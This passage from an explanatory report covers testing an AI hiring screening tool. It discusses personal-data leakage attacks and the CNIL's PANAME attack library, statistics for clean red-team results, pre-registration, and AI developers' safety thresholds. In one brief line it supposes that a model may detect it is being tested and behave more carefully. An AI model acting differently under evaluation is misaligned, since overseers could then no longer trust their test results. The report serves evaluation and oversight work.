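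A system can pass even if the model inside it fails. The CNIL accepts that access limits, changes to the output and security measures can make the likelihood of a leak to the system's users insignificant. Use of the system could then fall outside the GDPR, although the model itself would not. In this case the system must always undergo attack tests, and users must have no realistic way to access or copy the model.

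The conclusion can also become outdated as attacks improve, so the CNIL recommends regular checks. If someone later extracts personal data, the provider may have to report a breach within 72 hours. The provider is not necessarily at fault if its analysis was sound and nobody could have foreseen the new attack, but the regulator can still require it to retrain or withdraw the model.

### PANAME, a shared test library

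Many companies lack the expertise to run these attacks. The CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced an 18-month project to build a software library for running them. The CNIL's partners are the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital regulation unit PEReN and a research project led by the institute Inria. The partners saw three obstacles: research scattered over many papers, code written for experiments rather than industry, and no common way to program the tests.

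CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI published the first version of PANAME, an open-source library, on 7 December 2026 (Lausson, 2026, *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*). About thirty volunteer companies had tried it beforehand, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*. The library connects to a model, prepares the data, runs the attacks, calculates risk measures and writes a report. Its attacks include membership inference, data reconstruction and attribute inference, which tries to deduce a missing fact about a person. It can test a model using only the model's outputs or with access to its internal workings. The partners warn that a clean result cannot rule out leaks. They plan a scientific challenge and a workshop in early 2027.

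A common library should make results from different providers easier to compare, although each provider still has to decide what likelihood is insignificant. Some attacks also need extra models for comparison, and in its 2026 call for volunteers, *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)*, the CNIL asked companies whether they could supply them. The CNIL also noted that extracting personal data in a test can itself fall under the GDPR. It required participants to restrict access, keep records and not use the results to make decisions about individuals.

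The CNIL still links PANAME to the EDPB's 2024 opinion, but the law behind that opinion may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, including its definition of personal data. Providers should check the wording in force when they do their analysis.

### What zero observed leaks proves

Suppose testers probe a random sample of past applications and find no leaks. If each probe has the same probability p of a leak, independently of the others, the chance of n clean probes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

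(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean probes | Upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks in 50,000 comparable conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1% | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 1 |

The true leak rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test cannot show this. With 2,995 clean probes, the screening tool barely passes clause (b), even though the result is compatible with about 50 leaks in 50,000 conversations.

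With the same 2,995 probes, the three-verdict rule gives "insufficient information" for one to six leaks and a fail for seven or more. Many compliant tools would not pass. A tool with a true leak rate of 0.05 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through all 2,995 without a leak. To give it an 80 percent chance of passing, testers would need about 19,500 probes and would have to allow up to 12 leaks. A larger test with some leaks can therefore be better evidence of compliance than a smaller one with none.

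Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave. Kaur, of the security company APIsec, compares the chance of the result under two possible failure rates. For 520 prompts and rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent,

likelihood ratio = (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰ = 0.594/0.771 = 0.77

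A clean result would occur 59 percent of the time at the higher rate and 77 percent at the lower one, so it is only weak evidence for the lower rate. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 44 percent instead of 50. One failure among the 520 prompts would instead have raised it to about 61 percent. Testers would need 4,602 prompts without a failure to shift the odds by a factor of ten in favour of the lower rate.

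Clean results are more informative when failures are more common. At failure rates of 1 and 0.5 percent, 458 clean prompts are enough for the same tenfold change. Kaur therefore argues that such tests have some value and that each result should come with the claim it can support.

Unlike most testers, the provider of the screening tool may be able to probe every application in the training data. This would remove sampling error for those applications, but a different prompt or attack might still succeed.

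### Why similar probes count for less

The rule of three assumes independent probes. Testers often write a few templates and vary the names or wording, so if one version fails to draw out data, its close relatives probably will too. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research:

effective number of probes = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of probes per template, and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for independent results to 1 for identical ones. Suppose the testers run 3,000 probes from 120 templates, with 25 versions of each, and ρ is 0.1. The effective number of probes is 3,000/3.4, or about 880, and the upper bound rises from 0.1 percent to about 0.34 percent.

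Kaur cautions that this is only an approximation. A beta-binomial model, which lets the leak rate vary between templates, gives an upper bound of about 0.20 percent for the same data. By either calculation, the tool no longer passes clause (b). If all versions of a template always gave the same result, the 3,000 probes would count as 120, and the bound would be 2.5 percent. Testers cannot estimate ρ from a clean test, because every result is the same. They have to take it from earlier tests that did find leaks, or assume a cautious value.

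The independence assumption fails completely when an expert adapts each probe to the previous answer, so Kaur counts a campaign of a hundred such probes as a single trial. That one trial can still provide strong evidence. If a campaign would succeed against 90 percent of leaky models and 10 percent of safe ones, its failure reduces the odds that the model is leaky rather than safe by a factor of nine. With fixed prompts, it would take about 4,400 without a leak to provide equally strong evidence that a model's leak rate is 0.05 percent rather than 0.1 percent. A campaign that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence when it fails.

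Testers therefore need a positive control, a model known to leak. The provider could fine-tune a copy of the tool with planted canaries and no privacy protection, then run the same probes on it. If the probes find nothing in the copy, a clean result on the real tool means very little.

One shared cause can also produce thousands of clean results. The model may detect that it is being tested and behave more carefully, or a filter may block wording that all the probes share. More probes of the same kind would not reveal the problem. The figure of 50 leaks also applies only to conversations that resemble the probes. Real users may ask about other things, and the leak rate there could be higher.

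### Four possible pass rules

| Rule | The tool passes if | What the rule can miss |
|---|---|---|
| No leak | Testers find no personal data from training | Leaks that a small or weak test does not find |
| Bounded rate | The upper bound on the leak rate is below a limit | One person whose data come out every time |
| No excess | The tool reveals no more about people in the training data than about unseen people | Correct guesses about anyone |
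| Training guarantee | The provider trained with differential privacy at an agreed ε | Data from prompts or connected databases |

A rule that allows no leaks is easy to understand, but providers can pass more easily by running fewer probes. A tool that leaks in 1 percent of probes would pass a test of 100 probes about 37 percent of the time. The rule makes sense for very sensitive data such as medical details, as long as the policy also sets a minimum number and variety of probes.

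A bounded rate accounts for the size of the test, but it treats all leaks and all applicants alike. The employer can partly correct this by setting separate limits for sensitive details and by probing some applications many times.

Comparing results for people in the training data with results for people outside it separates memorisation from guessing. Suppose the tool gives the correct email address for 30 of 3,000 people in the training data and for 27 of 3,000 people who applied later. If every correct address counted as a leak, the tool would fail a bounded rate of 0.1 percent. But the excess is only 3 people, or 0.1 percentage points, so most of the addresses were probably guesses. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the excess is about 0.5 points, so the comparison doesn't show that the rate of memorisation is below 0.1 percent. The comparison also requires matched groups, as extraction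 tests do.

A training guarantee is the only one of the four that does not depend on which attacks the testers thought of. But it does not rule out leaks, and it is weaker when ε is large or a person's details appear in many records. Testing is still useful because a programming error could make the stated guarantee false.

For clause (b), a bounded rate matches the policy's wording most closely. The employer should also require at least 2,995 distinct applications, a fixed number of attempts for each, and a comparison group of later applicants to help explain any hits. It should investigate every confirmed repetition of a past applicant's data, even when the overall rate is within the limit. A provider that wants to claim anonymity under the GDPR would also have to consider each person and a wider range of attacks.

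### Whether output filters should count

An output filter removes personal data from the tool's answers before anyone sees them. Suppose testers find leaks for 40 of 3,000 applications without the filter and for none with it. The tool that recruiters use then passes clause (b), but the model inside it has still memorised the data.

The EDPB likewise notes that measures that change the output may make it harder to obtain data through queries, but may not protect against someone with direct access to the model. The filter should therefore count toward a claim about the system, but not one about the model. Its protection is lost if the provider gives the model to another company or someone copies it. Testers should report results with and without the filter, so that the employer knows how much its pass depends on it.

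A filter that removes every phone number will also remove the number of an applicant whom the recruiter is trying to call. One that removes only past applicants' numbers needs a list of them, so the provider has to keep the data it wants to protect. The filter's refusals might also confirm that a number is on the list. A filter can also miss data in a format that its designers did not expect, so the probes should include the formats and languages that appear in real applications. The employer should repeat the test whenever the provider changes the filter, even if the model stays the same.

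## Fixing the criteria before the results are seen

Every test of the screening tool involves choices about metrics, samples, probes and judges. A tester who makes these choices after seeing the results can often find a combination that gives a pass. Pre-registration prevents this by having the tester record the criteria and the planned analysis beforehand, in a dated document that nobody can alter.

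### How defensible choices bend a verdict

On clause (a), the screening tool's verdict was "insufficient information" because the interval for the difference in false negative rates extended beyond the tolerance of 8 points. If the employer disliked this verdict and went back to its data, any one of four changes would produce a pass.

| Change | 90% interval for the difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
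| None | 0.6 to 9.4 points | Insufficient information |
| Limit: a tolerance of 10 points instead of 8 | 0.6 to 9.4 points | Pass |
| Exclusions: leave out 7 rejected people in Group B whose forms were incomplete | −0.8 to 7.9 points | Pass |
| Group boundaries: merge Group B with a Group C, where the tool rejected 12 of 100 qualified people | −0.7 to 7.5 points | Pass |
| Metric: compare the share of rejected applicants who were qualified, 12.0 and 13.1 percent | −2.2 to 4.4 points | Pass |

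The employer could defend each change without lying. Group B does well on the last measure only because the tool also rejects more of the group's unqualified applicants, which lowers the share of qualified applicants among those rejected. Switching to that measure still sounds like an improvement, since it shows how many good candidates are among the rejected.

Clauses (b) and (c) offer further choices, such as how to word the probes and which AI judge to use. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how far such choices can move a result. The experiment tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let a number mentioned earlier pull an estimate towards it. Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the correct answer, three ways of mentioning it, five questions and two rules for outliers to make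 2,430 versions of the experiment. On an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1.

A researcher could have picked three models whose results agreed and reported a consistent effect across model families. Some of the spread is probably real, because models may differ in how strongly they anchor. Vaccaro presents the experiment as an illustration and draws no conclusion about anchoring, but it does show that a report of one version reveals little about the other 2,429.

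Repeating a test until the system passes also bends the verdict. Suppose the screening tool breaks clause (a) by so little that each test has a 5 percent chance of a false pass. If the employer runs ten independent tests, each on new applicants, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

or 40 percent. If the employer reports only the successful test, nobody else can tell it from a real pass. The risk is smaller for a tool that breaks the policy by more. With true false negative rates of 15 and 25 percent and 400 qualified people per group, a single test gives a false pass about 1 percent of the time, and ten tests give at least one about 11 percent of the time.

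A plan that allows ten attempts can keep the total risk within 5 percent by testing each one at the 0.5 percent level. If the tool rejected 60 people in Group A, it could then reject at most 65 in Group B and still pass, instead of 74. Pooling all ten samples into one test is usually better, since it estimates the difference much more precisely. Testing again after a genuine repair is legitimate because the repaired tool is a different system. The employer should still report every attempt, because otherwise it could restart the count by making a trivial change.

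### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Medicine has required registration for longer than most fields. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute between 1970 and 2012. They recalculated each trial's result on its primary outcome, the measure meant to decide whether the treatment works.

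| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| Compared the treatment with a placebo | 18 (60%) | 16 (64%) |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. Without registration, their investigators could have presented that outcome as the main one, and the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000.

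This does not prove that registration caused the drop, because all of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were. Anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain it. Routine heart care improved, for instance, so new treatments had less benefit to add. The institute also became more involved in designing and running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin rule out a shift away from placebos as an explanation and consider industry funding an unlikely one, but they state that their study design does not allow causal conclusions.

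Psychology shows a similar contrast. For a registered report, a journal reviews the study's plan and accepts or rejects the study for publication before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 44 percent of the registered reports and 96 percent of the ordinary papers.

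Registered reports fix the analysis in advance and prevent journals from rejecting a study because its result was negative. Researchers also choose whether to use the format, and may use it for hypotheses they are less sure of. Psychology studies with ordinary pre-registration, which journals still judge after seeing the results, do not consistently show fewer positive findings. Advance acceptance may therefore account for much of the gap in positive findings between registered reports and other studies.

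The most useful finding for compliance testing is that 12 of 25 heart trials had another positive outcome available. An employer that can choose among several metrics, groups and judges is in the same position as those investigators, and it has a financial interest in the result.

### What the plan has to fix

Vaccaro offers a template for experiments with AI agents. Much of it applies to compliance tests, which also need a consequence for each verdict and a tolerance set before testing, as in the draft standard prEN 18283. A plan for the screening tool could contain these entries.

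| Item | What the plan states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System version | The exact version, and the date of access if the provider can change it | Version 4.2 with its output filter, unchanged during the test |
| Prompts and settings | Every instruction word for word, the degree of randomness, limits on length and retries | One attempt per application, with the settings that recruiters use |
| Sample and stopping rule | Who counts, how testers select them and when collection ends | Everyone who applies from 1 March 2027, until each group has 2,000 qualified people |
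| Metrics and tolerances | The formula, the groups, the limit and the test | Difference in false negative rates of at most 8 points, equivalence test at the 5 percent level |
| Refusals and errors | How missing, blocked or unreadable output counts | A missing explanation counts as a violation |
| Judge and rubric | Who or what judges, with which version and instructions, and who settles disputes | Two blind reviewers, a third for disputes, version 3 of the rubric |
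| Action on each verdict | What happens after a pass, a fail or "insufficient information" | Release; hold back and repair; three months' use with a recruiter checking every rejection |

Vaccaro asks that the plan give the model's full identifier and the date of access, because providers sometimes change how a model behaves without changing its name. Prompts must appear word for word, since small differences in wording or layout can alter the output. If an AI model judges the results, the plan must also specify that model and its instructions.

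The criteria should cover refusals separately because the way they are counted can decide the result. Suppose reviewers sample 300 cases for clause (c), the tool gives no explanation in 30 of them, and 12 of the other 270 explanations break the content policy. The violation rate is 4.0 percent if the missing explanations count as compliant, 4.4 percent if testers leave them out, and 14 percent, clearly over the 5 percent limit, if they count as violations. The right choice depends on what a missing explanation means for the applicant, which the employer can judge before it knows how many explanations are missing.

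Published evaluations often omit the test date and model settings. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that test language models. Only 18.4 percent of the papers they examined in full text gave the date of the evaluation. Among those on models with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2 percent disclosed whether it was on. If a report leaves out a setting, readers cannot tell whether the testers chose it before or after seeing the results.

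Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, found similar gaps when they applied a common reporting format to more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Their reporting framework includes pre-registration, pilot runs and held-out data, but the cards contain only what published reports are likely to provide and leave advance commitments to linked registries. Readers can therefore learn from a well-filled card how testers ran a test, but they need the registry to find out when the testers chose the criteria.

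### Proving when the plan was made

The employer can deposit its plan in a public registry, which records the date and keeps the original. If the plan must stay secret for a while, the employer can publish a hash, which is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different string, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. When the employer reveals the plan, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text is the same.

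An outsider has to receive the hash before the test, because the employer could change a date in its own files. The employer could also submit hashes of ten plans and reveal only the most convenient plan, so the outsider should disclose how many hashes it received.

A registration date does not show what the testers already knew. They could try many prompts, find one that gives a pass and register it as though it were their first idea. Vaccaro's template therefore has researchers report how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they tested and whether early results influenced the plan, and attest that data collection has not begun. Trying fifteen prompts is not necessarily wrong, since a pilot is the best way to find unclear questions, but researchers should tell readers about all fifteen.

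Held-out data, which are cases that nobody used to build the tool, write the rubric or choose the limits, give better protection because they do not depend on the tester's honesty. The employer can use the 2,000 applicants it has already examined as a pilot and run the registered test only on people who apply later, since it cannot have tuned anything to applications that do not exist yet. If the employer adjusts the tool after seeing the result, those later applications become part of the development data and no longer give this protection in a retest.

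### Looking at the data early

A test on 2,000 qualified people per group may take months, and the employer will want to check the results along the way. If it stops at the first pass, the risk of a false pass grows with each check. For a tool just beyond the tolerance, five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5 percent level would produce a false pass about 13 percent of the time, and ten checks about 17 percent. The rate for ten checks is lower than the 40 percent for ten independent tests because each check reuses the earlier data.

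Statisticians solved this problem long ago for clinical trials, where stopping early can save lives. The plan states when the looks at the data will happen and sets a stricter requirement for each, so that the total risk stays at 5 percent. With one look halfway and one at the end, the O'Brien–Fleming rule requires a p-value below about 0.009 at the first and about 0.047 at the second. If the tool rejects 15 percent of qualified people in Group A, the rule gives the following limits.

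| Look | Qualified people per group | Measured difference needed for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 1,000 | Below about 4 points |
| End | 2,000 | Below about 6 points |

A single test at the end would also require a difference below about 6 points, so the extra look makes the final criterion almost no stricter. With the extra look, an excellent tool could pass in half the time.

Some early looks at the results need no such correction. Stopping because the tool is clearly failing cannot produce a false pass, and one severe violation fails the tool on clause (c) whenever it is found. Testers can also check the overall rejection rate without seeing anyone's group, then adjust the sample size. Vaccaro's template allows larger changes between stages if the plan states the rule for them beforehand. In one example, researchers will switch to harder questions if a pilot shows accuracy above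 90 percent.

An unplanned extension is harder to justify. The employer's first 400 qualified people per group gave a verdict of "insufficient information", and adding applicants until the verdict improves would be taking repeated looks at the data. If the plan did not include a second stage, the employer can test a new sample separately. Two tests at the 5 percent level carry a combined false-pass risk of almost 10 percent, so the employer should report both results.

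### Keeping to a plan that fails

*Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) gives an example of following a plan even when the results are bad. Xun studied a small language model that answers questions about cause and effect in artificial scenarios. Earlier work had found that the model contained information about the true causes but did not use it in its answers. Xun wanted to know whether changing the model's internal activity could make it use this information, and set three requirements to check beforehand.

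| Question | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can the effect be measured in enough scenarios? | At least 25 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Does the model represent two kinds of evidence in similar ways? | Similarity of at least 0.7 | 0.061 to 0.068 |
| Does a detector trained on some kinds of scenario work on others? | AUC above a preset minimum | 0.366 in the worst case, where guessing gives 0.5 |

All three failed. Xun's rules prohibited lowering a threshold after seeing data, and each failure led to a next step that Xun had written in advance. The sentences announcing each possible outcome were also written beforehand.

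In the main test, the intervention failed three of five criteria. The model's remaining bias towards misleading evidence had to be 0.08 or less, but was 0.382. Xun first recorded that the intervention had disturbed the model without helping it. The detailed records then showed that the detector meant to trigger the intervention had not fired once in the 2,400 answers that needed it, so the intervention had never been tested on them. Xun logged the correction and registered an amendment removing the detector before collecting new data. With the intervention at full strength, the bias fell to 0.264, still more than three times the limit, and the plan ruled out the follow-up experiment.

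The example comes from one researcher and a very small model, so it cannot show how much pre-registration improves results in general. The hashing is also weak because Xun used MD5, an old method that lets someone create two different files with the same hash. A dishonest tester could prepare two such plans and reveal whichever suited the results. A newer method such as SHA-256 prevents this.

A good plan can still need changes. The employer should label each deviation with its date, its reason and whether anyone had seen results by then. It should also report the verdict under the original plan. Suppose the employer discovers halfway through that 40 applicants applied twice, and sensibly removes the duplicates. If both analyses give the same verdict, the change hardly matters. If only the revised analysis gives a pass, readers can judge whether the reason is good enough.

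### Thresholds in developers' safety policies

Some AI developers publish safety policies in which they describe a dangerous capability, set a threshold for it and commit in advance to what they will do when their models reach it. These developers have an interest in finding that their models have not reached the threshold.

These commitments can change quickly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Versions 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 took effect within ten weeks, on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. The company publishes the earlier versions and a marked-up comparison for each of these revisions, so outsiders can see which words changed, but a comparison does not by itself explain why. A reader who wanted to know whether the company moved a threshold after its models had come close to it would also have to compare the revision dates with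 the dates of the test results.

Anthropic explains changes to its safety goals in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, which keeps the original wording of former goals and reports what became of them. In February 2026, the company set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match or exceed what all the participants in its bug bounty, a reward programme for outsiders, could find together. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October, ahead of its January 2027 target. The claim is easy to trace in this record, but the criterion was loose. Anthropic had said it would judge whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate", but it set no numerical threshold and made the judgement itself.

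A dispute over one threshold in late 2026 shows why the details matter. The threshold concerns AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company said it was plausible that it had exceeded that factor (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

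METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the private version and other internal data. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold for an early warning.

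On the same day, METR published its own measurement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on a capability index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

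Under a rule with three verdicts, an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 around a threshold of 2 means "insufficient information". The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is a more serious problem for an advance commitment, because someone who chose the analysis after seeing the data could have placed Anthropic well below or well above the threshold. The result also depends on the comparison period, which for METR was March 2024 to October 2025, and on how much of the acceleration is attributed to AI. A testable threshold would specify the analysis, the comparison period and the method of attribution in advance.

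On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. In an earlier amendment, it had said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a passage Zinner quotes from the new filing, the company based its decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". On 9 November, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but that this assessment was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

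Declaring a danger threshold met on the basis of a forecast is the cautious choice, because waiting for conclusive measurements could mean acting too late. But outsiders can check a forecast less easily than a measurement, and a company could use an optimistic forecast to put off a declaration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check its measurement either. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. A policy that relies on forecasts should therefore say who makes them, which indicators they use, and how sure the forecasters must be before the company acts.

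### Objections and replies

AI systems change so fast that a plan may be out of date before the test ends. The employer can tie each plan to one version of the system and state which changes require a new test. If the criteria need to change, the employer can register a dated amendment before collecting the data it covers. Applying the old and new criteria to the same version would show whether the amendment makes passing easier.

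Fixed criteria also miss harms that nobody foresaw. Reviewers can record these in an exploratory review alongside the registered test. An unexpected harm can be a good reason to hold back a tool that passed, but a tool that failed should not be approved because the review found an unexpected strength. The employer can then add a criterion for the new kind of harm and test it on new data, since reviewers who search long enough will find some patterns that are due only to chance.

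A team may also commit to a bad criterion. Vaccaro accepts that researchers will sometimes have to report analyses they no longer consider the best. The danger is greater for the employer, because a poor metric could let a harmful tool pass. Clause (a), for example, does not account for the 15-point gap in false positive rates. A pilot and an outside review of the plan would catch some of these mistakes. If the employer discovers one later, it should still publish the verdict under the original criterion, explain the flaw and delay the release if necessary.

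Publishing a test lets developers tune their systems to it. A provider that knew the exact leakage probes for clause (b) could block those and leave the system open to similar ones. Before the test, the employer can publish the metric, the limit, the method for choosing probes and a hash of the probes, while keeping the probes secret until the test is over. The employer then needs new probes for the next version. A provider can still optimise for the metric, so the employer has to choose one it would be happy to see improve.

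The economist John Horton and colleagues doubt that pre-registration is worthwhile when an AI experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make pre-registration more necessary, because researchers can try many versions until one works. This seems right for compliance tests, where the tester often wants a particular answer. Low costs also make a stricter plan affordable. The employer can register twenty prompts instead of one and require the tool to pass with every one of them.

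Sharing the code and data, another suggested alternative, lets others repeat the final analysis, but the published code may not record the versions the testers tried and dropped.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, cite a survey in which researchers reported that pre-registration led to more stress and longer projects, but still recommended it. They note that AI conferences and journals do not require it. A small employer could reduce the burden by using a standard plan and changing only the entries that differ for its tool. This would save the most work in choosing metrics and tests, but the employer would still have to decide how large a difference between groups it can justify.

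## Combining human review and numerical tests into one decision

The employer has a verdict on each clause of its policy, but it must make a single decision about releasing the screening tool. The verdict on clause (a), fairness, is "insufficient information". Clause (b), leakage, passes after 3,000 clean probes of different applications, five more than the minimum. The verdict on the 5 percent limit in clause (c), content, is also "insufficient information". The overall decision depends on the rule for combining these verdicts, which the employer should choose before testing begins.

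### Four rules for combining verdicts

The strictest rule requires every criterion to pass. The tool fails if any criterion fails. If none fails but at least one has insufficient information, the overall verdict is "insufficient information".

A weighted score turns each result into points, multiplies the points by a weight and compares the total with a pass mark. Good results on one measure can therefore make up for bad results on another.

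With ordered gates, testers apply the criteria in order and stop at the first one the tool fails. A tool that passes every gate would also have passed under the strictest rule, so the main difference is how long testing takes. The probes for clause (b) might take a day, while finding 2,000 qualified people in each group takes months. Testing leakage first could spare the employer a long fairness test on a tool it would reject anyway. But the provider learns of faults one at a time, and each repaired version has to start again at the first gate.

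A panel reads all the evidence and reaches a judgement, so it can consider matters that no criterion covers, such as the 15-point gap in false positive rates. But nobody can calculate its error rates in advance, and its members may convince themselves that the verdict the employer wants is right. The employer could give the same file to two panels to see whether they agree. It could also let the panel make a verdict stricter but never more lenient, which removes much of the temptation to favour the employer while keeping most of the benefit of using a panel.

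### How a weighted score hides a leak

Suppose the employer scores the tool from 0 to 100 on four measures and sets a pass mark of 85. Accuracy is the percentage of correct decisions, which was 81.5% (1,630 of 2,000). The fairness score is 100 minus the difference in false negative rates, in percentage points. The other two scores are the percentages of clean probes and compliant explanations.

| Measure | Score | Weight | Points |
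|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.5 | 40% | 32.6 |
| Fairness | 95 | 20% | 19.0 |
| Leakage | 100 | 20% | 20.0 |
| Content | 96 | 20% | 19.2 |
| Total | | 100% | 90.8 |

The tool passes comfortably. It would still reach 85 points if 29 percent of the probes drew out personal data, which is 290 times the limit in clause (b).

Better accuracy can also offset a leak in the total score. Suppose the provider switches to a larger model, which raises accuracy from 81.5 to 86.5 percent and the leak rate from 0 to 10 percent. The tool gains 2 points for accuracy and loses 2 for leakage, so its total stays at 90.8. The danger is realistic because larger models tend to memorise more.

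The employer could instead give zero points for leakage whenever the rate reaches 0.1 percent. Because the pass mark is 85 out of 100, this guarantees a fail only if leakage counts for more than 15 percent of the score. If it counted for 10 percent, a leaking tool that averaged 95 on the other measures would pass with 85.5 points. A leaking tool would always fail at a weight of 20 percent, but the employer would then have made leakage a criterion that must pass, and it would be clearer to say so. A weighted score is more useful for ranking tools that have already passed every clause.

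### Error rates when every criterion must pass

Suppose the tool breaks clause (b) and meets the other two. Under the strictest rule, it can pass only if the leakage test wrongly passes it:

P(all three tests pass) ≤ P(the leakage test passes) ≤ 5%

Suppose a tool must pass a test for every clause of the policy, and each test has at most a 5 percent chance of passing a tool that breaks its clause. A tool that breaks any clause then has at most a 5 percent chance of passing overall. Statisticians call this the intersection-union principle. The limit holds however many clauses the policy has, even if the test results are related. If the tool breaks two clauses and the tests are independent, the chance is at most 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. The same principle explains why equivalence tests on many groups need no correction for multiple comparisons when every group must pass.

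The principle gives no protection if the employer treats "insufficient information" as a pass. With 400 qualified people per group, a tool whose actual false negative rates are 15 percent for one group and 25 percent for the other would then pass the fairness test about four times in five.

False fails become more common with each added clause. If three independent tests each wrongly fail a compliant system 5 percent of the time, the chance that at least one does so is

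1 − 0.95³ = 0.14

or 14 percent. If the three results are related, the chance lies somewhere between 5 and 15 percent.

A compliant tool is even more likely to end up with "insufficient information". If it has an 80 percent chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has only a 51 percent chance of passing all of them. To have an 80 percent chance of passing all three, it needs about a 93 percent chance on each. The test for clause (a) would then need about 3,100 qualified people per group instead of 1,975, if the true rates are 15 and 20 percent.

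If an employer found this too demanding and accepted two passes out of three, a tool that leaked so badly that it always failed clause (b) could still pass overall. If the tool met the other two clauses and had a 95 percent chance of passing each, it would pass 90 percent of the time. Collecting more data is a safer way to reduce false fails than relaxing the rule.

### The verdict on the screening tool

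The employer's plan allows three months of use after a result of "insufficient information", while a recruiter checks every rejection. Before that period begins, a reviewer reading a targeted sample of explanations finds one that advises an applicant not to mention a disability in future applications. A second reviewer independently rates it a severe violation, because the advice implies that the disability counted against the applicant.

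| Rule | Before the discovery | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Every criterion must pass | Insufficient information | Fail |
| Weighted score | Pass, 90.8 points | Pass, at least 90.7 points |
| Gates in the order severe violations, leakage, content rate, fairness | Insufficient information at the third gate | Fail at the first gate |
| Panel | Depends on its members | Depends on its members, unless severe violations bind them |

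The case hardly changes the weighted score. Only the random sample of 300 explanations counts towards the content score, and even if testers added this case to the 12 violations in that sample, the tool would lose less than a tenth of a point. A panel would be wrong to dismiss the case as one in 10,000, because the reviewers have read only 500 of the 10,000 explanations.

Clause (c) bans severe violations outright, so the system fails. More fairness data cannot change that verdict, and the three months of supervised use are no longer an option.

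The employer should find out how far the problem extends. Reviewers can read every explanation that mentions a disability or an illness, and testers can submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in whether they mention a disability, then compare the decisions. The explanation may have exposed the tool's actual reason for rejecting someone. If so, a filter that deletes the word "disability" from the explanations would hide the discrimination and leave the rejections unchanged. Clause (a) would not detect this discrimination, because it compares only Groups A and B. If the tool is already in use elsewhere, the provider should warn its other customers, and they should reconsider the affected applicants.

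The repaired tool needs a new plan and a new test of all three clauses, because changing the explanations may also affect decisions or leaks. Even if 300 new applications that mention a disability produced no severe violations, the upper bound on the rate of severe violations among such applications would still be about 1 percent, so the employer should keep reading the explanations for these applications after release.

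### Vetoes, second reviews and waivers

If a single severe case is enough to fail a system, the result is sensitive to reviewers' mistakes. A reviewer who wrongly rates 1 in 1,000 acceptable explanations as severe has a 26 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm when reading 300 of them. Requiring two reviewers to agree would almost eliminate false alarms but miss more real violations. If each recognises 90 percent of severe cases, both will recognise only 81 percent.

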